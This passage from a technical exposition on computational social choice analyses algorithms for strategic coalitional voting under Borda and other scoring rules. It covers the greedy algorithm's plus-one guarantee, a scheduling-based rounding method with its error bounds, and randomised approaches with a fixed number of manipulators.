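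The algorithm can also go wrong later. Zuckerman and colleagues give an election with seven candidates and five truthful voters, in which p has 5 points, c1 to c5 have 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, and a sixth rival, d, has none. Greedy always ranks d second, and the others fare as follows:

| Greedy ballots | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 5 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
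| 2 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 17 |
| 3 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 23 |
| 4 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Four ballots can elect p if we keep the first two greedy ballots, then give c1 to c5 3, 4, 0, 1 and 2 points on the third ballot and 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0 on the fourth. All five finish on 28 points, one behind p. The third greedy ballot is the mistake, because it evens out the rivals' scores when only one ballot is left.

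### The plus-one theorem

Zuckerman and colleagues proved that the algorithm never does worse than in these examples.

**Theorem.** If k manipulators can elect p under the Borda rule, the greedy algorithm elects p with at most k+1 ballots.

Davies and colleagues describe the proof as "long and intricate", but its plan is simple. It compares p with the average score of a group of strong rivals. If some set of k ballots can elect p, p can reach this average. The strongest rival is never far above the average, and one more ballot is worth more to p than that difference.

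To define the group G, we let the algorithm write k ballots and then one extra ballot whose points we ignore. G starts with the rival with the highest truthful score, or all such rivals if several tie. We then add every rival that the algorithm ranked below a member of G on any of these ballots, and repeat until no more qualify. In the election with seven candidates, G starts with c5. The second ballot ranks c1 to c4 below c5, so they join, but d never does.

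The members of G take the last places on every ballot, since any outsider ranked below a member would have joined G. If G has g members, each greedy ballot gives them 0 + 1 + ... + (g−1) points in total, the least that any ballot can give to g candidates. The extra ballot ensures that no outsider ends with more points than a member of G, so the strongest rival is always in G.

Now let q(k) be the average score in G after k greedy ballots. Any other k ballots give the group at least as many points, so they leave at least one member on q(k) or more. The score of p can't exceed S(p) + k(m−1). If any k ballots can elect p, it follows that

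S(p) + k(m−1) ≥ q(k).

This is the partial-sum condition from earlier, applied to the group G.

The longest part of the proof shows that when the final scores in G are listed in decreasing order, each is at most one point below the one before. This follows from the one-point difference between neighbouring places on a Borda ballot. Suppose the algorithm ranks rival x above rival y on one ballot and below y on the next, so that x has overtaken y or drawn level. List the rivals from y up to x in the order of the first ballot. Each receives one point more than the rival before it and did not have a higher score beforehand, so from one rival to the next the new scores can fall by any amount but rise by at most one point. The last score on the list is at least as high as the first. The scores must therefore rise back from any value below the first in steps of at most one point, and must have risen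 to any value above it in such steps. This means that when the scores on the list are sorted, there is no gap of more than one point between neighbours.

Later ballots don't create a gap of more than one point between neighbouring scores either. If two rivals next to each other in the current order differ by one point, the next ballot makes them level, and if they are level, it puts them one point apart. This is why the five strong rivals in the election with seven candidates alternate between equal scores and scores spread over four points. Zuckerman and colleagues then link every member of G to the original leaders through overlapping lists of this kind. If a rival joins G because of the first ballot, the argument is the same with x and y exchanged.

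If neighbouring scores in a group of g differ by at most one point, the highest is at most (g−1)/2 points above the group's average. It reaches that bound when each score is exactly one point below the last. Since G has at most m−1 members, the strongest rival is at most (m−2)/2 points above the average of G.

One more greedy ballot raises the average by at most (m−2)/2 as well. New rivals may join G at this point, but none of them has a higher score than the existing members, so they cannot push the average up. After k+1 ballots the strongest rival therefore has at most

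q(k) + (m−2)/2 + (m−2)/2 ≤ S(p) + k(m−1) + (m−2)

points. Candidate p has S(p) + (k+1)(m−1), which is at least one point more. ∎

Zuckerman and colleagues break ties against p, but the spare point at the end makes the theorem true under both conventions. If k ballots can bring p level with the strongest rival, k+1 greedy ballots are enough to win outright. The convention does affect individual examples. In the small election, an outright win takes three manipulators, so the greedy algorithm is exact if ties go against p and uses one manipulator too many if they go for p. In the election with seven candidates, it uses one too many under both conventions.

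### What the theorem leaves open

If the greedy algorithm stops after k ballots, the minimum number of manipulators, k*, is either k or k−1. Deciding which is the only hard part of the Borda problem. In the elections constructed for the NP-hardness proof, the choice is between 3 and 2.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better approximation factor than this algorithm does. It finds the exact minimum when k* is 0 or 1. For larger k*, it uses at most (k*+1)/k* times the minimum, a factor that is never more than 1.5, the limit from the previous section.

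We can often settle which number is right without a search. The proof uses only the fact that k satisfies the partial-sum condition, not that k ballots can elect p. Let B be the smallest k that satisfies this condition for every group of rivals, which is our earlier lower bound from the sorted leads, rounded up. Then k* is at least B, and the algorithm uses at most B+1 ballots, so sorting and adding the leads determines k* to within one without writing a ballot. The algorithm has found the minimum if it stops at B, and the question stays open only if it stops at B+1. In the election with seven candidates, c1 to c5 give the strictest condition. Their leads add up to 75 and fall by at most 20 per ballot, so B = 4. The algorithm stops at five, and showing that four are enough takes a better set of ballots.

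The guarantee does not tell us how often the algorithm uses the extra manipulator, so Davies and colleagues investigated this by experiment. It also assumes that another manipulator is available. Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, in *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules*, object that adding a manipulator is a strong operation, because a single Borda ballot can change the difference between p and its strongest competitor by a number of points proportional to m. For example, in the election with 100 candidates, p loses by 49 points when a coalition fixed at two members follows the greedy algorithm, although a different pair of ballots would have given p a share of first place.

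### Manipulators with different weights

With weighted manipulators, the algorithm multiplies each ballot's points by the voter's weight and is otherwise unchanged. Zuckerman and colleagues prove their theorem for this more general case. If manipulators with a given list of weights can elect p, the greedy algorithm succeeds once further manipulators join with a total weight of at least the largest weight on the list. When all the weights are 1, one extra manipulator is enough.

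The only change to the proof is that neighbouring ranks now differ in points by the ballot's weight. The gaps between the final scores can therefore be as wide as the largest weight w, and the strongest rival can be w(m−2)/2 points above the average. Extra ballots with a total weight of w make up for this, as before.

In the three-candidate election from the discussion of weighted voters, rivals a and b each have room for 6 points, and the manipulators have weights 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. They can elect p by giving 3 + 3 points to one rival and 2 + 2 + 2 to the other. The greedy algorithm, taking them in this order, gives 3 points to a, 3 to b, 2 to a, 2 to b and 2 to a, so a ends up with 7. If a sixth manipulator of weight 3 joins, the room grows to 12 points for each rival. Then a has 7 and b has 8, so p wins. A sixth manipulator of weight 1 would also be enough here.

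Zuckerman and colleagues argue informally that the algorithm should rarely be wrong. It can fail only if the coalition's total weight falls in a window no wider than its largest single weight, and a randomly chosen total is unlikely to fall there. This argument is convincing for a large coalition of voters with similar weights, but much less so when one shareholder has half of the coalition's votes, because the window can then be as wide as half the coalition's total weight.

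### Greedy ballots under other scoring rules

For t-approval the algorithm is exact, by Lin's argument. For veto, Zuckerman and colleagues prove the same with a shorter version of the Borda proof. The rivals that matter finish within one point of each other, so the highest of them has their average score, rounded up. Any coalition of the same size leaves some rival with at least that many points, so no other set of ballots does better.

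Xia and colleagues asked in 2010 what additive error the greedy algorithm has for scoring rules in general. The answer cannot be one, or any other constant. The example that showed a greedy choice failing with three different scores used the vector (3, 3, 3, 1, 0), where last place costs a rival 3 points relative to p and the place above it costs 2. We can enlarge it to 14 candidates, with the vector (3, ..., 3, 1, 0). Suppose that four rivals lead p by 4 points, eight lead by 3, and one more, d, is far behind. (Truthful ballots can produce these leads. Two end in p > d, one in a > p and one in a > d, where a is a rival with a lead of 3. Two end in b > d for each of the seven other rivals b with that lead, and one ends in d > c for each rival c with a lead of 4.)

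Eight manipulators can elect p. They put each rival with a lead of 4 next to last on two ballots, and each rival with a lead of 3 last on one ballot. Fewer than eight are not enough, because the leads add up to 40 and each ballot removes 5. The greedy algorithm takes ten:

| Greedy ballots | Rivals 4 ahead | Rivals 3 ahead | Rivals 2 ahead | Rivals 1 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
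| 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After six ballots, eight rivals are still slightly ahead, and each ballot can deal with only two of them. With ten times as many rivals at each size of lead, for 122 candidates in total, the minimum is 80 ballots and the algorithm uses 100. The error grows to 20 ballots, roughly a sixth of the number of candidates.

The Borda proof fails for the rule with three scores because an extra ballot helps p too little. Under Borda, each extra ballot gains p at least m/2 points on the average of the strong rivals, which is more than the gap between that average and the top rival. Under the rule with three scores, each ballot cuts the leads of twelve rivals by 5 points in total, or less than half a point each on average.

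Procaccia and Rosenschein had earlier bounded the algorithm's error for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates. Zuckerman and colleagues, who include both of them, call that bound very loose and say it gives no results for unweighted coalitions. Nobody seems to have precisely answered Xia and colleagues' question since.

Xia and colleagues note that the greedy algorithm is in effect a step-by-step version of the level algorithm from scheduling, which always runs the job with the most work left on the fastest machine. The level algorithm is optimal if jobs can switch machines at any moment, which in voting terms means that ballots can be split into fractions. In the small election, the first greedy ballot brings all three rivals to 5 points. A second ballot divided equally among three rotating orders of the rivals would then give each rival one more point and let p tie for first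 place.

The guarantee can fail for rules that are not scoring rules. One example is Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Davies and colleagues show that under this rule there is no limit on how many extra manipulators the greedy algorithm may need, even when the number of candidates is fixed.

### Teams that vote before they negotiate

The same guarantee holds when a negotiation follows the vote. Schmerler and Hazon (2021), in *Strategic Voting in the Context of Negotiating Teams*, consider a team, such as the members of an agricultural cooperative, that negotiates with another party. The team combines its members' rankings of the possible outcomes into a single order, for instance by Borda score. The two parties then take turns proposing outcomes, and a rejected outcome cannot be proposed again. If both sides know each other's order and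 act rationally, they reach an outcome that both rank near the top. To find it, one compares the two sides' favourites, then their top two, then their top three, and so on until the lists share an outcome. If they share exactly one, that is the result.

A manipulator in the team may now have to do more than support the preferred outcome. In an example from the paper, the other party's order is b > p > a > c, and the team's truthful Borda scores are 8 for b, 8 for p, 5 for a and 3 for c. For p to be the only outcome that the lists share, b must be outside the team's top two. A single manipulator therefore has to raise a above b, which requires ranking a first and b last. The ballot a > p > c > b gives p 10 points and a and b 8 each, and the alphabetical tie-break favours a. If the manipulator ranked p first, a would have at most 7 points and stay behind b.

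Schmerler and Hazon prove that the coalition's problem is NP-hard under Borda. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum, and the same guarantee holds for coalitions that want to prevent an outcome. Under t-approval the problem stays in P. The proof follows the pattern of the set G but uses two sets, one of outcomes that always take the top places on the manipulators' ballots and one of outcomes that always take the bottom places.

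Schmerler, Hazon and Kraus (2022), in *Strategic Voting in the Context of Stable-Matching of Teams*, apply the idea to matching, for example of student teams with project supervisors. Each team again combines its members' rankings by Borda score. The Gale–Shapley algorithm then pairs the two sides, with one side making proposals and the other provisionally keeping the best proposal so far. If the manipulators' team is on the proposing side, they identify the supervisors who would prevent the match they want if the team ranked them above the target. Each manipulator puts the target first and these supervisors last, in reverse order of their current standing, and at most one extra manipulator is necessary. If the team is on the receiving side, the manipulators may need two extra.

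## How close can one come under an arbitrary scoring rule?

Under the Borda rule, the greedy algorithm needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum, but under some rules with only three scores its error grows with the number of candidates, m. Xia and colleagues found a method that works for every scoring rule and uses at most m−2 extra manipulators. They first let the manipulators split their votes, which makes the problem easy, and then replace the fractional votes with whole ballots.

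### Rivals as jobs and ranks as machines

Suppose that manipulators may cast divisible votes, for instance 60% of a vote for p > a > b > c and 40% for p > c > b > a. Finding the best divisible votes turns out to be the same as a well-studied scheduling problem. A workshop has m−1 jobs and m−1 machines, each with its own speed. The workers may take a job off one machine and continue it on another at any moment without losing time, but a job can't be on two machines at once. They want to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The election translates into the workshop as follows:

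| Election | Workshop |
|---|---|
| Rival | Job |
| The rival's lead over p, or 0 if it is not ahead | Amount of work in the job |
| Rank below p, from 2 to m | Machine |
| s1 minus the score of the rank | Speed of the machine |
| Ballot of one manipulator | One hour in which no job changes machines |
| Number of manipulators | Total time in hours |

The speed of a machine is the penalty of the corresponding rank, as defined in an earlier section. Last place is the fastest machine because p gains the most points on the rival ranked there. A ballot gives each rival one rank and each rank one rival, just as each job is on one machine at any moment. A job with no work left may stay on a machine, since pulling further ahead of a rival does not hurt p.

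If jobs may change machines only on the hour, a schedule is a list of whole ballots, and the shortest schedule takes exactly k* hours. This version of the scheduling problem is therefore as hard as manipulation. Xia and colleagues conclude from their hardness proof for an invented scoring rule that this scheduling problem is strongly NP-complete when machines have different speeds. A textbook by Michael Pinedo had claimed that a polynomial algorithm for machines of equal speed also works for machines of different speeds, but Xia and colleagues report, after corresponding with Pinedo, that the claim is wrong. The algorithm is correct for equal speeds. It always works on the jobs with the most work left, and in an election it solves t-approval, where every rank earns either one point or none.

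If jobs may change machines at any moment, a schedule is a list of divisible votes. Let w be the length of the shortest such schedule. Then w is the smallest weight with which a single manipulator casting a divisible vote can elect p. Manipulators with one divisible vote each can elect p exactly when there are at least w of them, so their minimum number is ⌈w⌉. Whole ballots are a special case of divisible votes, so k* is at least ⌈w⌉.

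### A formula for the shortest schedule

Sort the amounts of work so that L1 ≥ L2 ≥ ... ≥ L(m−1), and the speeds so that v1 ≥ v2 ≥ ... ≥ v(m−1). Thus v1 is s1 − sm, the speed of last place, v2 is s1 − s(m−1), and so on. Assume that at least one rival is ahead of p. Then w is the largest of the m−1 ratios

(L1 + ... + Lj) / (v1 + ... + vj), for j = 1, 2, ..., m−1.

Soper and Strusevich (2014) call this formula well known in *Power of Preemption on Uniform Parallel Machines*. Epstein and Tassa, in *Optimal Preemptive Scheduling for General Target Functions*, credit Liu and Yang with the lower bound, and Horvath, Lam and Sethi with the proof that some schedule always reaches it.

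The lower bound holds for the same reason as our earlier bound on k*, which has the same ratios. The j largest jobs occupy at most j machines at any moment, so every schedule is at least as long as the largest ratio.

We can use the level algorithm to show that some schedule is no longer than the largest ratio. The algorithm always puts the jobs with more work left on the faster machines. Jobs with equal amounts left take equal turns on their machines, so their amounts stay equal. No job ever overtakes another, because the two would first have to reach equal amounts.

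Suppose the last job finishes at time T, and let G be the set of jobs that are level with the largest remaining job just before T. No job outside G was ever level with a member of G, since it would then have stayed level until the end. The members of G were thus always the largest remaining jobs. If there are g of them, they occupied the g fastest machines the whole time, and their total work is T·(v1 + ... + vg). They are also the g largest jobs at the start, so T equals the ratio for j = g. No schedule can be shorter than the largest ratio, and T is itself one of the ratios, so T is the largest ratio. ∎

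Our earlier bound on k* rearranges the partial-sum condition on the gaps, so k manipulators meet that condition exactly when k is at least w. (Replacing negative leads by 0 doesn't change this, because adding rivals who are not ahead to a group never increases its ratio.) Divisible votes can therefore elect p whenever the condition holds, so if k manipulators satisfy it and still can't elect p, the only obstacle is that they can't split their ballots.

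Xia and colleagues illustrate the reduction with four truthful Borda voters who cast c1 > p > c2 > c3, c2 > c1 > p > c3, c3 > c2 > c1 > p and c1 > c2 > c3 > p. Candidate p scores 3, while c1, c2 and c3 score 9, 8 and 4, so they lead p by 6, 5 and 1. The speeds are 3 for last place, 2 for third and 1 for second.

| Rivals in the group | Total lead | Total speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
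| c1, c2 | 11 | 5 | 11/5 |
| c1, c2, c3 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

So w = 11/5, and at least three manipulators are needed. The rivals c1 and c2 lead by a combined 11 points, and two manipulators can remove at most 10 of these because c1 and c2 can't both be last on the same ballot. Two would be enough to overcome c1's lead alone, or to remove 12 points from the three leads combined.

### From fractions to whole ballots

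We cut a schedule of length w wherever a job changes machines. Between two cuts, the rivals stay in the same order, so each piece corresponds to one ranking. The number of ballots with that ranking is the length of the piece, rounded up to a whole number. Every rival then loses at least as much of its lead as in the original schedule, so p wins.

A schedule with q changes has q + 1 pieces. Rounding up adds less than one ballot to each piece, so the total is less than w + q + 1. Since the total is a whole number, it is at most ⌈w⌉ + q. Each change adds at most one ballot, so we need a shortest schedule with few changes.

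The level algorithm is a poor choice for this, because it can make (m−1)(m−2)/2 changes, or 36 with ten candidates. Xia and colleagues use an algorithm by Gonzalez and Sahni, which makes at most m−2, or 8 with ten candidates. Epstein and Tassa describe a later, simplified form. For our purpose, it works as follows:

1. Work out how much each machine can do in w hours. This is its capacity.
2. Take the largest job that is not yet on the schedule. If it is no larger than the smallest remaining capacity, give it the machine with that capacity for the whole time and repeat this step.
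3. Otherwise find two machines next to each other in order of capacity, such that the job is at most as large as the larger capacity and at least as large as the smaller one.
4. Start the job on the slower of these machines and move it to the faster one at a time t, chosen so that the job is finished exactly at time w.
5. Combine the unused parts of the two machines, which are the faster one before t and the slower one after t. They form a single machine that is free for the whole w hours. Go back to step 2 until no jobs are left.

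A suitable t always exists in step 4. As the time t at which the job moves goes from 0 to w, the job goes from running entirely on the faster machine to running entirely on the slower one, and the work done falls continuously from the larger capacity to the smaller. The remaining jobs still fit because any group of machines that includes the combined one has lost capacity exactly equal to the size of the job just placed, and each machine faster than the combined one can handle a job at least as large as any that remain.

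Each job adds at most one time at which machines change, and the last job gets the machine that is left, so m−1 jobs add at most m−2 such times. Epstein and Tassa note that the number of interruptions in Gonzalez and Sahni's schedule can't be lowered in general, because for some inputs every shortest schedule needs that many.

In the example, the capacities are 33/5 for last place, 22/5 for third and 11/5 for second. The largest job, c1, has 6 units of work, which is between the first two capacities. If c1 spends t hours in third place and the rest in last, it loses 33/5 − t points, which equals 6 when t = 3/5. This leaves 3/5 of an hour in last place and 8/5 in third, worth 9/5 + 16/5 = 5 points, which is exactly the lead of c2. Second place is left for c3.

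| Time | Second place | Third place | Last place | Ballots after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3/5 of an hour | c3 | c1 | c2 | 1 |
| Remaining 8/5 hours | c3 | c2 | c1 | 2 |

The three ballots bring p to 12 points and all three rivals to 10. Three is therefore the minimum, and p even wins outright. (Xia and colleagues round in a slightly different way. They assign one manipulator to each hour and add another for each change within that hour, which gives four ballots here. Their method has the same guarantee, but it never uses fewer ballots than rounding up each piece.)

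Rounding can miss the minimum even when w is a whole number. In the small election, where the leads are 3, 4 and 5, w is 2 and two ballots are enough. The algorithm above gives p > c2 > c3 > c1 and p > c1 > c3 > c2 half an hour each, and p > c1 > c2 > c3 a full hour. Rounding then gives three ballots, the same number as the greedy algorithm. A schedule of two whole ballots has the same length, but the algorithm doesn't search for it.

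### What the guarantee is worth

The rounding method and the formula together place k* between ⌈w⌉ and ⌈w⌉ + m − 2. If w is 300.4 and there are ten candidates, k* is at least 301 and at most 309. A coalition smaller than this range cannot elect p, and a larger one can. Zuckerman and colleagues argued informally that, under Borda, a coalition's size is unlikely to fall in the uncertain range when there are few candidates compared with manipulators. Xia and colleagues therefore extend this argument to every scoring rule.

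The argument is much weaker when the coalition is small and there are many candidates. In the Borda election with 2,400 rivals from the hardness proof, w is 2, and the argument guarantees only that k* is at most 2,401. The greedy algorithm's guarantee for Borda leaves only 2 and 3 as possible values of k*.

The range shrinks when few rivals are ahead of p. A rival who is not ahead is a job with no work and causes no change. Suppose r rivals are ahead, and consider the group whose ratio determines w. The group's total work equals the total capacity of the same number of fastest machines, so its last rival fits exactly on the group's remaining machine and causes no change either. There are therefore at most r−1 changes, which bounds the additive error by r−1. With one rival ahead of p the method is exact, and with two it uses at most one more manipulator than necessary, however many candidates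 there are.

The method also works for weighted manipulators. Each one takes a stretch of the schedule as long as their weight. If the ranking changes during that stretch, they cast the ranking that takes up the largest part of it. A separate new manipulator casts each remaining ranking, with a weight equal to the length of its part, which is at most half of the stretch. So if a coalition's total weight is at least w and its heaviest member has weight W, adding m−2 or fewer manipulators is enough to elect p, and none of them needs a weight above W/2.

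In the three-candidate Borda election from the discussion of weighted voters, for example, both rivals lead p by 18 points, and three manipulators of weight 4 (so w = 12) fail because they can't split evenly. The shortest schedule puts a last for six hours and then b last for six hours, so the change comes halfway through the second manipulator's stretch. Adding one manipulator of weight 2 is enough, while the greedy algorithm's guarantee allows for an additional weight of 4. With four candidates, both guarantees allow for an additional weight of W. With more than four, the greedy algorithm's guarantee is better, but it applies only to Borda.

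### Elections that use up the whole error

Xia and colleagues show with two constructions that their analysis can't be improved. In one, k* itself is far above w, and in the other, the rounding uses more manipulators than necessary.

An example of the gap between k* and w has four candidates and the scoring vector (23, 23, 22, 0). A manipulator who ranks p first reduces the last-ranked rival's lead over p by 23 points and the third-ranked rival's lead by one point, but doesn't change the second-ranked rival's lead. There are 12 truthful voters. Three rank p last, and each rival is third on one of their ballots. The other nine rank p third, and each rival is last on three of their ballots. Compared with a candidate ranked first on every ballot, p loses 3·23 + 9 = 78 points and each rival loses 1 + 3·23 = 70, so each rival leads p by 8 points.

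A single divisible vote is enough. If the manipulator divides it equally among p > c1 > c2 > c3, p > c2 > c3 > c1 and p > c3 > c1 > c2, each rival loses 23/3 + 1/3 = 8 points. With two whole ballots, however, at least one rival is never last, so it loses at most one point per ballot and stays ahead of p. Three whole ballots are therefore necessary, and the three listed above are enough.

The general construction sets M = m(m−1)(m−2) and awards 0 points for last place, M−2 for second-to-last, and M−1 for every other place. With m(m−1) truthful voters arranged in the same way, every rival leads the chosen candidate by m(m−2) points. One divisible vote cuts each lead by M/(m−1) = m(m−2) points, so w = 1. With fewer than m−1 whole ballots, some rival is never ranked last and its lead shrinks by at most m−2 points, so k* = m−1.

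The minimum may be m−2 manipulators away from ⌈w⌉, so no algorithm can guarantee a result closer to ⌈w⌉ than that. In this election, the rounding method finds the minimum. A better way of rounding might still stay closer to k*.

The other construction, which addresses this possibility, has four candidates, the scoring vector (6, 1, 0, 0) and again 12 truthful voters. Every candidate is first on three of the truthful ballots, and each rival is second on four, so p has 18 points and each rival has 22, a lead of 4. A manipulator who ranks p first cuts the lead of the rival ranked second by 5 and the other two leads by 6. Any one such ballot elects p, so k* = 1.

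The shortest schedule takes w = 12/17 of an hour, the largest of the ratios 4/6, 8/12 and 12/17. Since 12/17 is the ratio for all three rivals together, the schedule can't take more than 4 points off any rival's lead. But a rival who was never second would lose 6·12/17 points, which is more than 4, so each rival must be second for 4/17 of an hour. The schedule therefore contains at least three different rankings, and rounding turns them into at least three ballots, although one is enough.

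For m candidates the vector is (m+2, 1, 0, ..., 0) and every rival leads by m points. One ballot elects p, but every shortest schedule contains at least m−1 rankings. Any algorithm whose output includes all the rankings of a shortest schedule therefore uses at least m−2 manipulators too many. (Xia and colleagues give the length of the schedule as (m−1)/m, which is correct only for m = 3. It should be m(m−1)/(m² + m − 3), but their argument still holds.)

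The waste in this election comes from scheduling the jobs to finish in 12/17 of an hour, although the coalition can't use less than one whole ballot. If we set the schedule length to ⌈w⌉ instead of w, every job is smaller than the smallest capacity, and the algorithm finds the single ballot. The additive error remains at most m−2. The change has no effect when w is already a whole number, as in the small election.

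Both constructions use only three different scores, so the exact algorithm for rules with few scores solves them in polynomial time. They limit the accuracy of computing w and rounding, but they don't show that a small additive error is hard to achieve by other means. Xia and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an additive error below m−2 for every scoring rule. The only known obstacle is that such an algorithm can't always have zero error unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-hard for Borda.

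### An error that depends on the size of the coalition

Eight years later, *Approximating Bribery in Scoring Rules* (Keller, Hassidim and Hazon, 2018) gave a partial answer with a randomised algorithm whose additive error grows roughly with the square root of k* rather than with the number of candidates. *Approximating Weighted and Priced Bribery in Scoring Rules* (2019), by the same researchers, describes it in more detail. The algorithm applies to scoring rules they call non-concentrated, in which the average of s2, ..., sm is at most (1−ε)·s1 for some constant ε > 0 that does not depend on m. Plurality, Borda and the Dowdall rule, which has the vector (1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/m), meet this condition. Veto does not, because its average is (m−2)/(m−1), which approaches 1 as m grows.

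We should subtract sm from all the scores before checking this condition. Keller and colleagues give m², m²−1, ..., m²−m+1 as an example of a rule that fails it. But this is the Borda vector with the same number added to every score, so it elects the same candidates as Borda and needs the same number of manipulators.

For a given k, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the integer program for the count matrix with fractions allowed, so that the highest final score among the rivals is as low as possible.
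2. Divide all the entries by k. Every row and every column then adds up to 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, such a matrix is a weighted average of whole ballots, and at most (m−1)² different ballots are necessary. The proof picks out one ballot after another with Hall's theorem, as in the conversion theorem.
3. Let each of the k manipulators draw one of these ballots at random, with the weights as probabilities.
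4. Add √k·(ln N)³ manipulators who rank p first and the rivals in random order, where N is the number of truthful voters times the number of candidates.

On average, the random ballots in step 3 give each rival the same number of points as the fractional solution. With high probability, no rival exceeds its average by more than about s1·√k points, apart from logarithmic factors. The additional manipulators make up for this excess, because under a non-concentrated rule each of them gains p at least ε·s1 points on average against every rival. The algorithm tries k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and with high probability p wins by the time k reaches k*. The condition on the scores appears in the 2018 version of the theorem but not in the 2019 version, whose proof still uses it in step 4. Step 4 would fail under veto, since a ballot with a random order of the rivals gains p only 1/(m−1) of a point on average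 against each of them.

The proof compares the random ballots with the fractional solution rather than the best whole ballots, so p already wins with high probability when k reaches ⌈w⌉. For non-concentrated rules, k* can therefore exceed w by only about √w, up to logarithmic factors. The construction with w = 1 and k* = m−1 does not contradict this, because its rule gives the top score to all but two ranks and is therefore as concentrated as veto for large m.

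Keller and colleagues note that their guarantee improves on m−2 when k* grows more slowly than m^(2−δ) for some constant δ > 0. This comparison is about growth rates, and the logarithmic factor is large for elections of ordinary size. With 100 candidates and 1,000 truthful voters, (ln N)³ is more than 1,500, so even for k = 1 the proof adds far more manipulators than Xia and colleagues, who add at most 98. With 10,000 candidates, three truthful voters and k = 2, the proof adds about 1,550 manipulators, compared with 9,998. The analysis is worst-case and doesn't try to keep the constants small, and the random ballots may do much better in practice.

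Some rules are concentrated and also have too many different scores for the exact algorithm. For example, a rule could give the same score to all but the last √m ranks. With 100 candidates, the top 90 ranks would earn 10 points each, and the last ten would earn 9, 8, ..., 0. As m grows, the average score approaches the top score and the number of different scores increases without limit. For such rules, the best proven additive error still seems to be m−2.

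## What can be guaranteed when the number of manipulators is fixed?

The guarantees so far allow the coalition to add manipulators, which isn't always possible. For example, nine allies on a committee of twenty can't appoint a tenth, and a group of shareholders can't create a new shareholder with the right number of votes. Keller and colleagues therefore fix the number of manipulators, k, and ask how well p can do with their votes.

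The manipulators then try to keep the highest final score among the rivals as low as possible. Let T* be the lowest value that k ballots can achieve. The coalition can elect p exactly when T* is at most p's final score, S(p) + k·s1. Deciding whether it can is NP-hard under Borda even for two manipulators, so computing T* is too.

An algorithm has an additive error of E points if its ballots always keep every rival at or below T* + E. Such an algorithm elects p whenever some set of k ballots lets p beat every rival by at least E points. If p can win only by a smaller margin, the algorithm may fail to elect p.

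### The greedy algorithm's error in points

The proof of the plus-one theorem for Borda also shows that the greedy algorithm's additive error is at most (m−2)/2 points for every k. This is because T* is at least the average score in the group G after k greedy ballots, and the strongest rival is at most (m−2)/2 points above that average.

The error can be this large, as in the earlier election with 100 candidates, where p finishes 49 points behind instead of tying. Keller and colleagues give a family of examples with three manipulators and n rivals who all start level. The second greedy ballot reverses the first and the third repeats the first, so one rival receives 2(n−1) points. Their alternative ballots, for n divisible by 3, give no rival more than 5n/3 − 2 points.

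When the number of rivals n is odd, three ballots can give every rival the same number of points. With five rivals, the ballots can award them (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), (2, 3, 4, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 0, 3, 1). Each rival then receives 6 points, while the greedy algorithm gives one of them 8. The difference of 2 equals (m−2)/2 for m = 6 candidates.

### Choosing whole columns

The algorithm of Keller and colleagues starts from a linear program, which is like an integer program except that the unknowns may be fractions, and which can be solved in polynomial time. The obvious linear program allows fractions in the count matrix, but it is too optimistic here because it in effect lets the manipulators split their votes.

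Keller and colleagues therefore let the unknowns stand for whole columns of the relaxed score matrix. A column, which they call a configuration, is a collection of k scores for one rival, with repeats allowed. For a trial value T, a rival may use only columns that keep its final score at or below T. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the smallest T, called T0 here, for which each rival can divide itself among its permitted columns, in shares that add up to 1, so that the rivals use every score k times in total.
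2. For each rival, draw one of its columns at random, with the shares as probabilities.
3. List all the drawn scores from highest to lowest. Change the first k entries to the highest score, the next k to the second highest, and so on.
4. Convert the resulting relaxed matrix into ballots.

Since the best real ballots also satisfy the linear program, T0 is at most T*. If T0 is above p's final score, k manipulators cannot elect p. This test can rule out a win when the partial-sum condition does not. For example, in the earlier election with one manipulator and three rivals with gaps of 1, no permitted column contains the score 2, so the linear program rules out a win.

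There can be too many columns to list. With 100 candidates and ten manipulators, a rival could receive about 39 trillion collections of scores. The algorithm instead solves the dual program, which assigns a weight to each score and a limit to each rival. The total weight of a permitted column must not exceed its rival's limit. To look for a violation, the algorithm finds the collection of k scores with the greatest total weight whose points stay within a given total. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and filling in a table solves it in fewer than a million steps per rival in this example. The ellipsoid method, a way of solving linear programs, needs only polynomially many of these checks, and the columns they produce are enough to solve the original program.

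Keller and colleagues illustrate this with six candidates and two Borda manipulators. The rivals have 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 points and p has none, so p will finish on 10. Their solver gave c5 a share of about 0.7 for the column {3, 0} and 0.3 for {2, 1}. One complete solution with these shares is:

| Rival | Truthful score | Gap | Column with share 0.7 | Column with share 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 5 | 5 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
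| c2 | 6 | 4 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| c3 | 6 | 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| c4 | 6 | 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| c5 | 7 | 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

Either complete set of columns elects p. But each rival draws separately, so c5 may draw its second column while c1 and c3 draw their first. The drawn scores are 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the repair has to change one of the 2s to a 3 and one of the 1s to a 0. If both changes affect c5, p ties for first place. If c3 gets the extra point, it finishes on 11 and beats p. The program therefore repeats the draw many times and keeps the best result. In a tie, it gives the higher score to the rival with the lower current total.

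### What the repair costs

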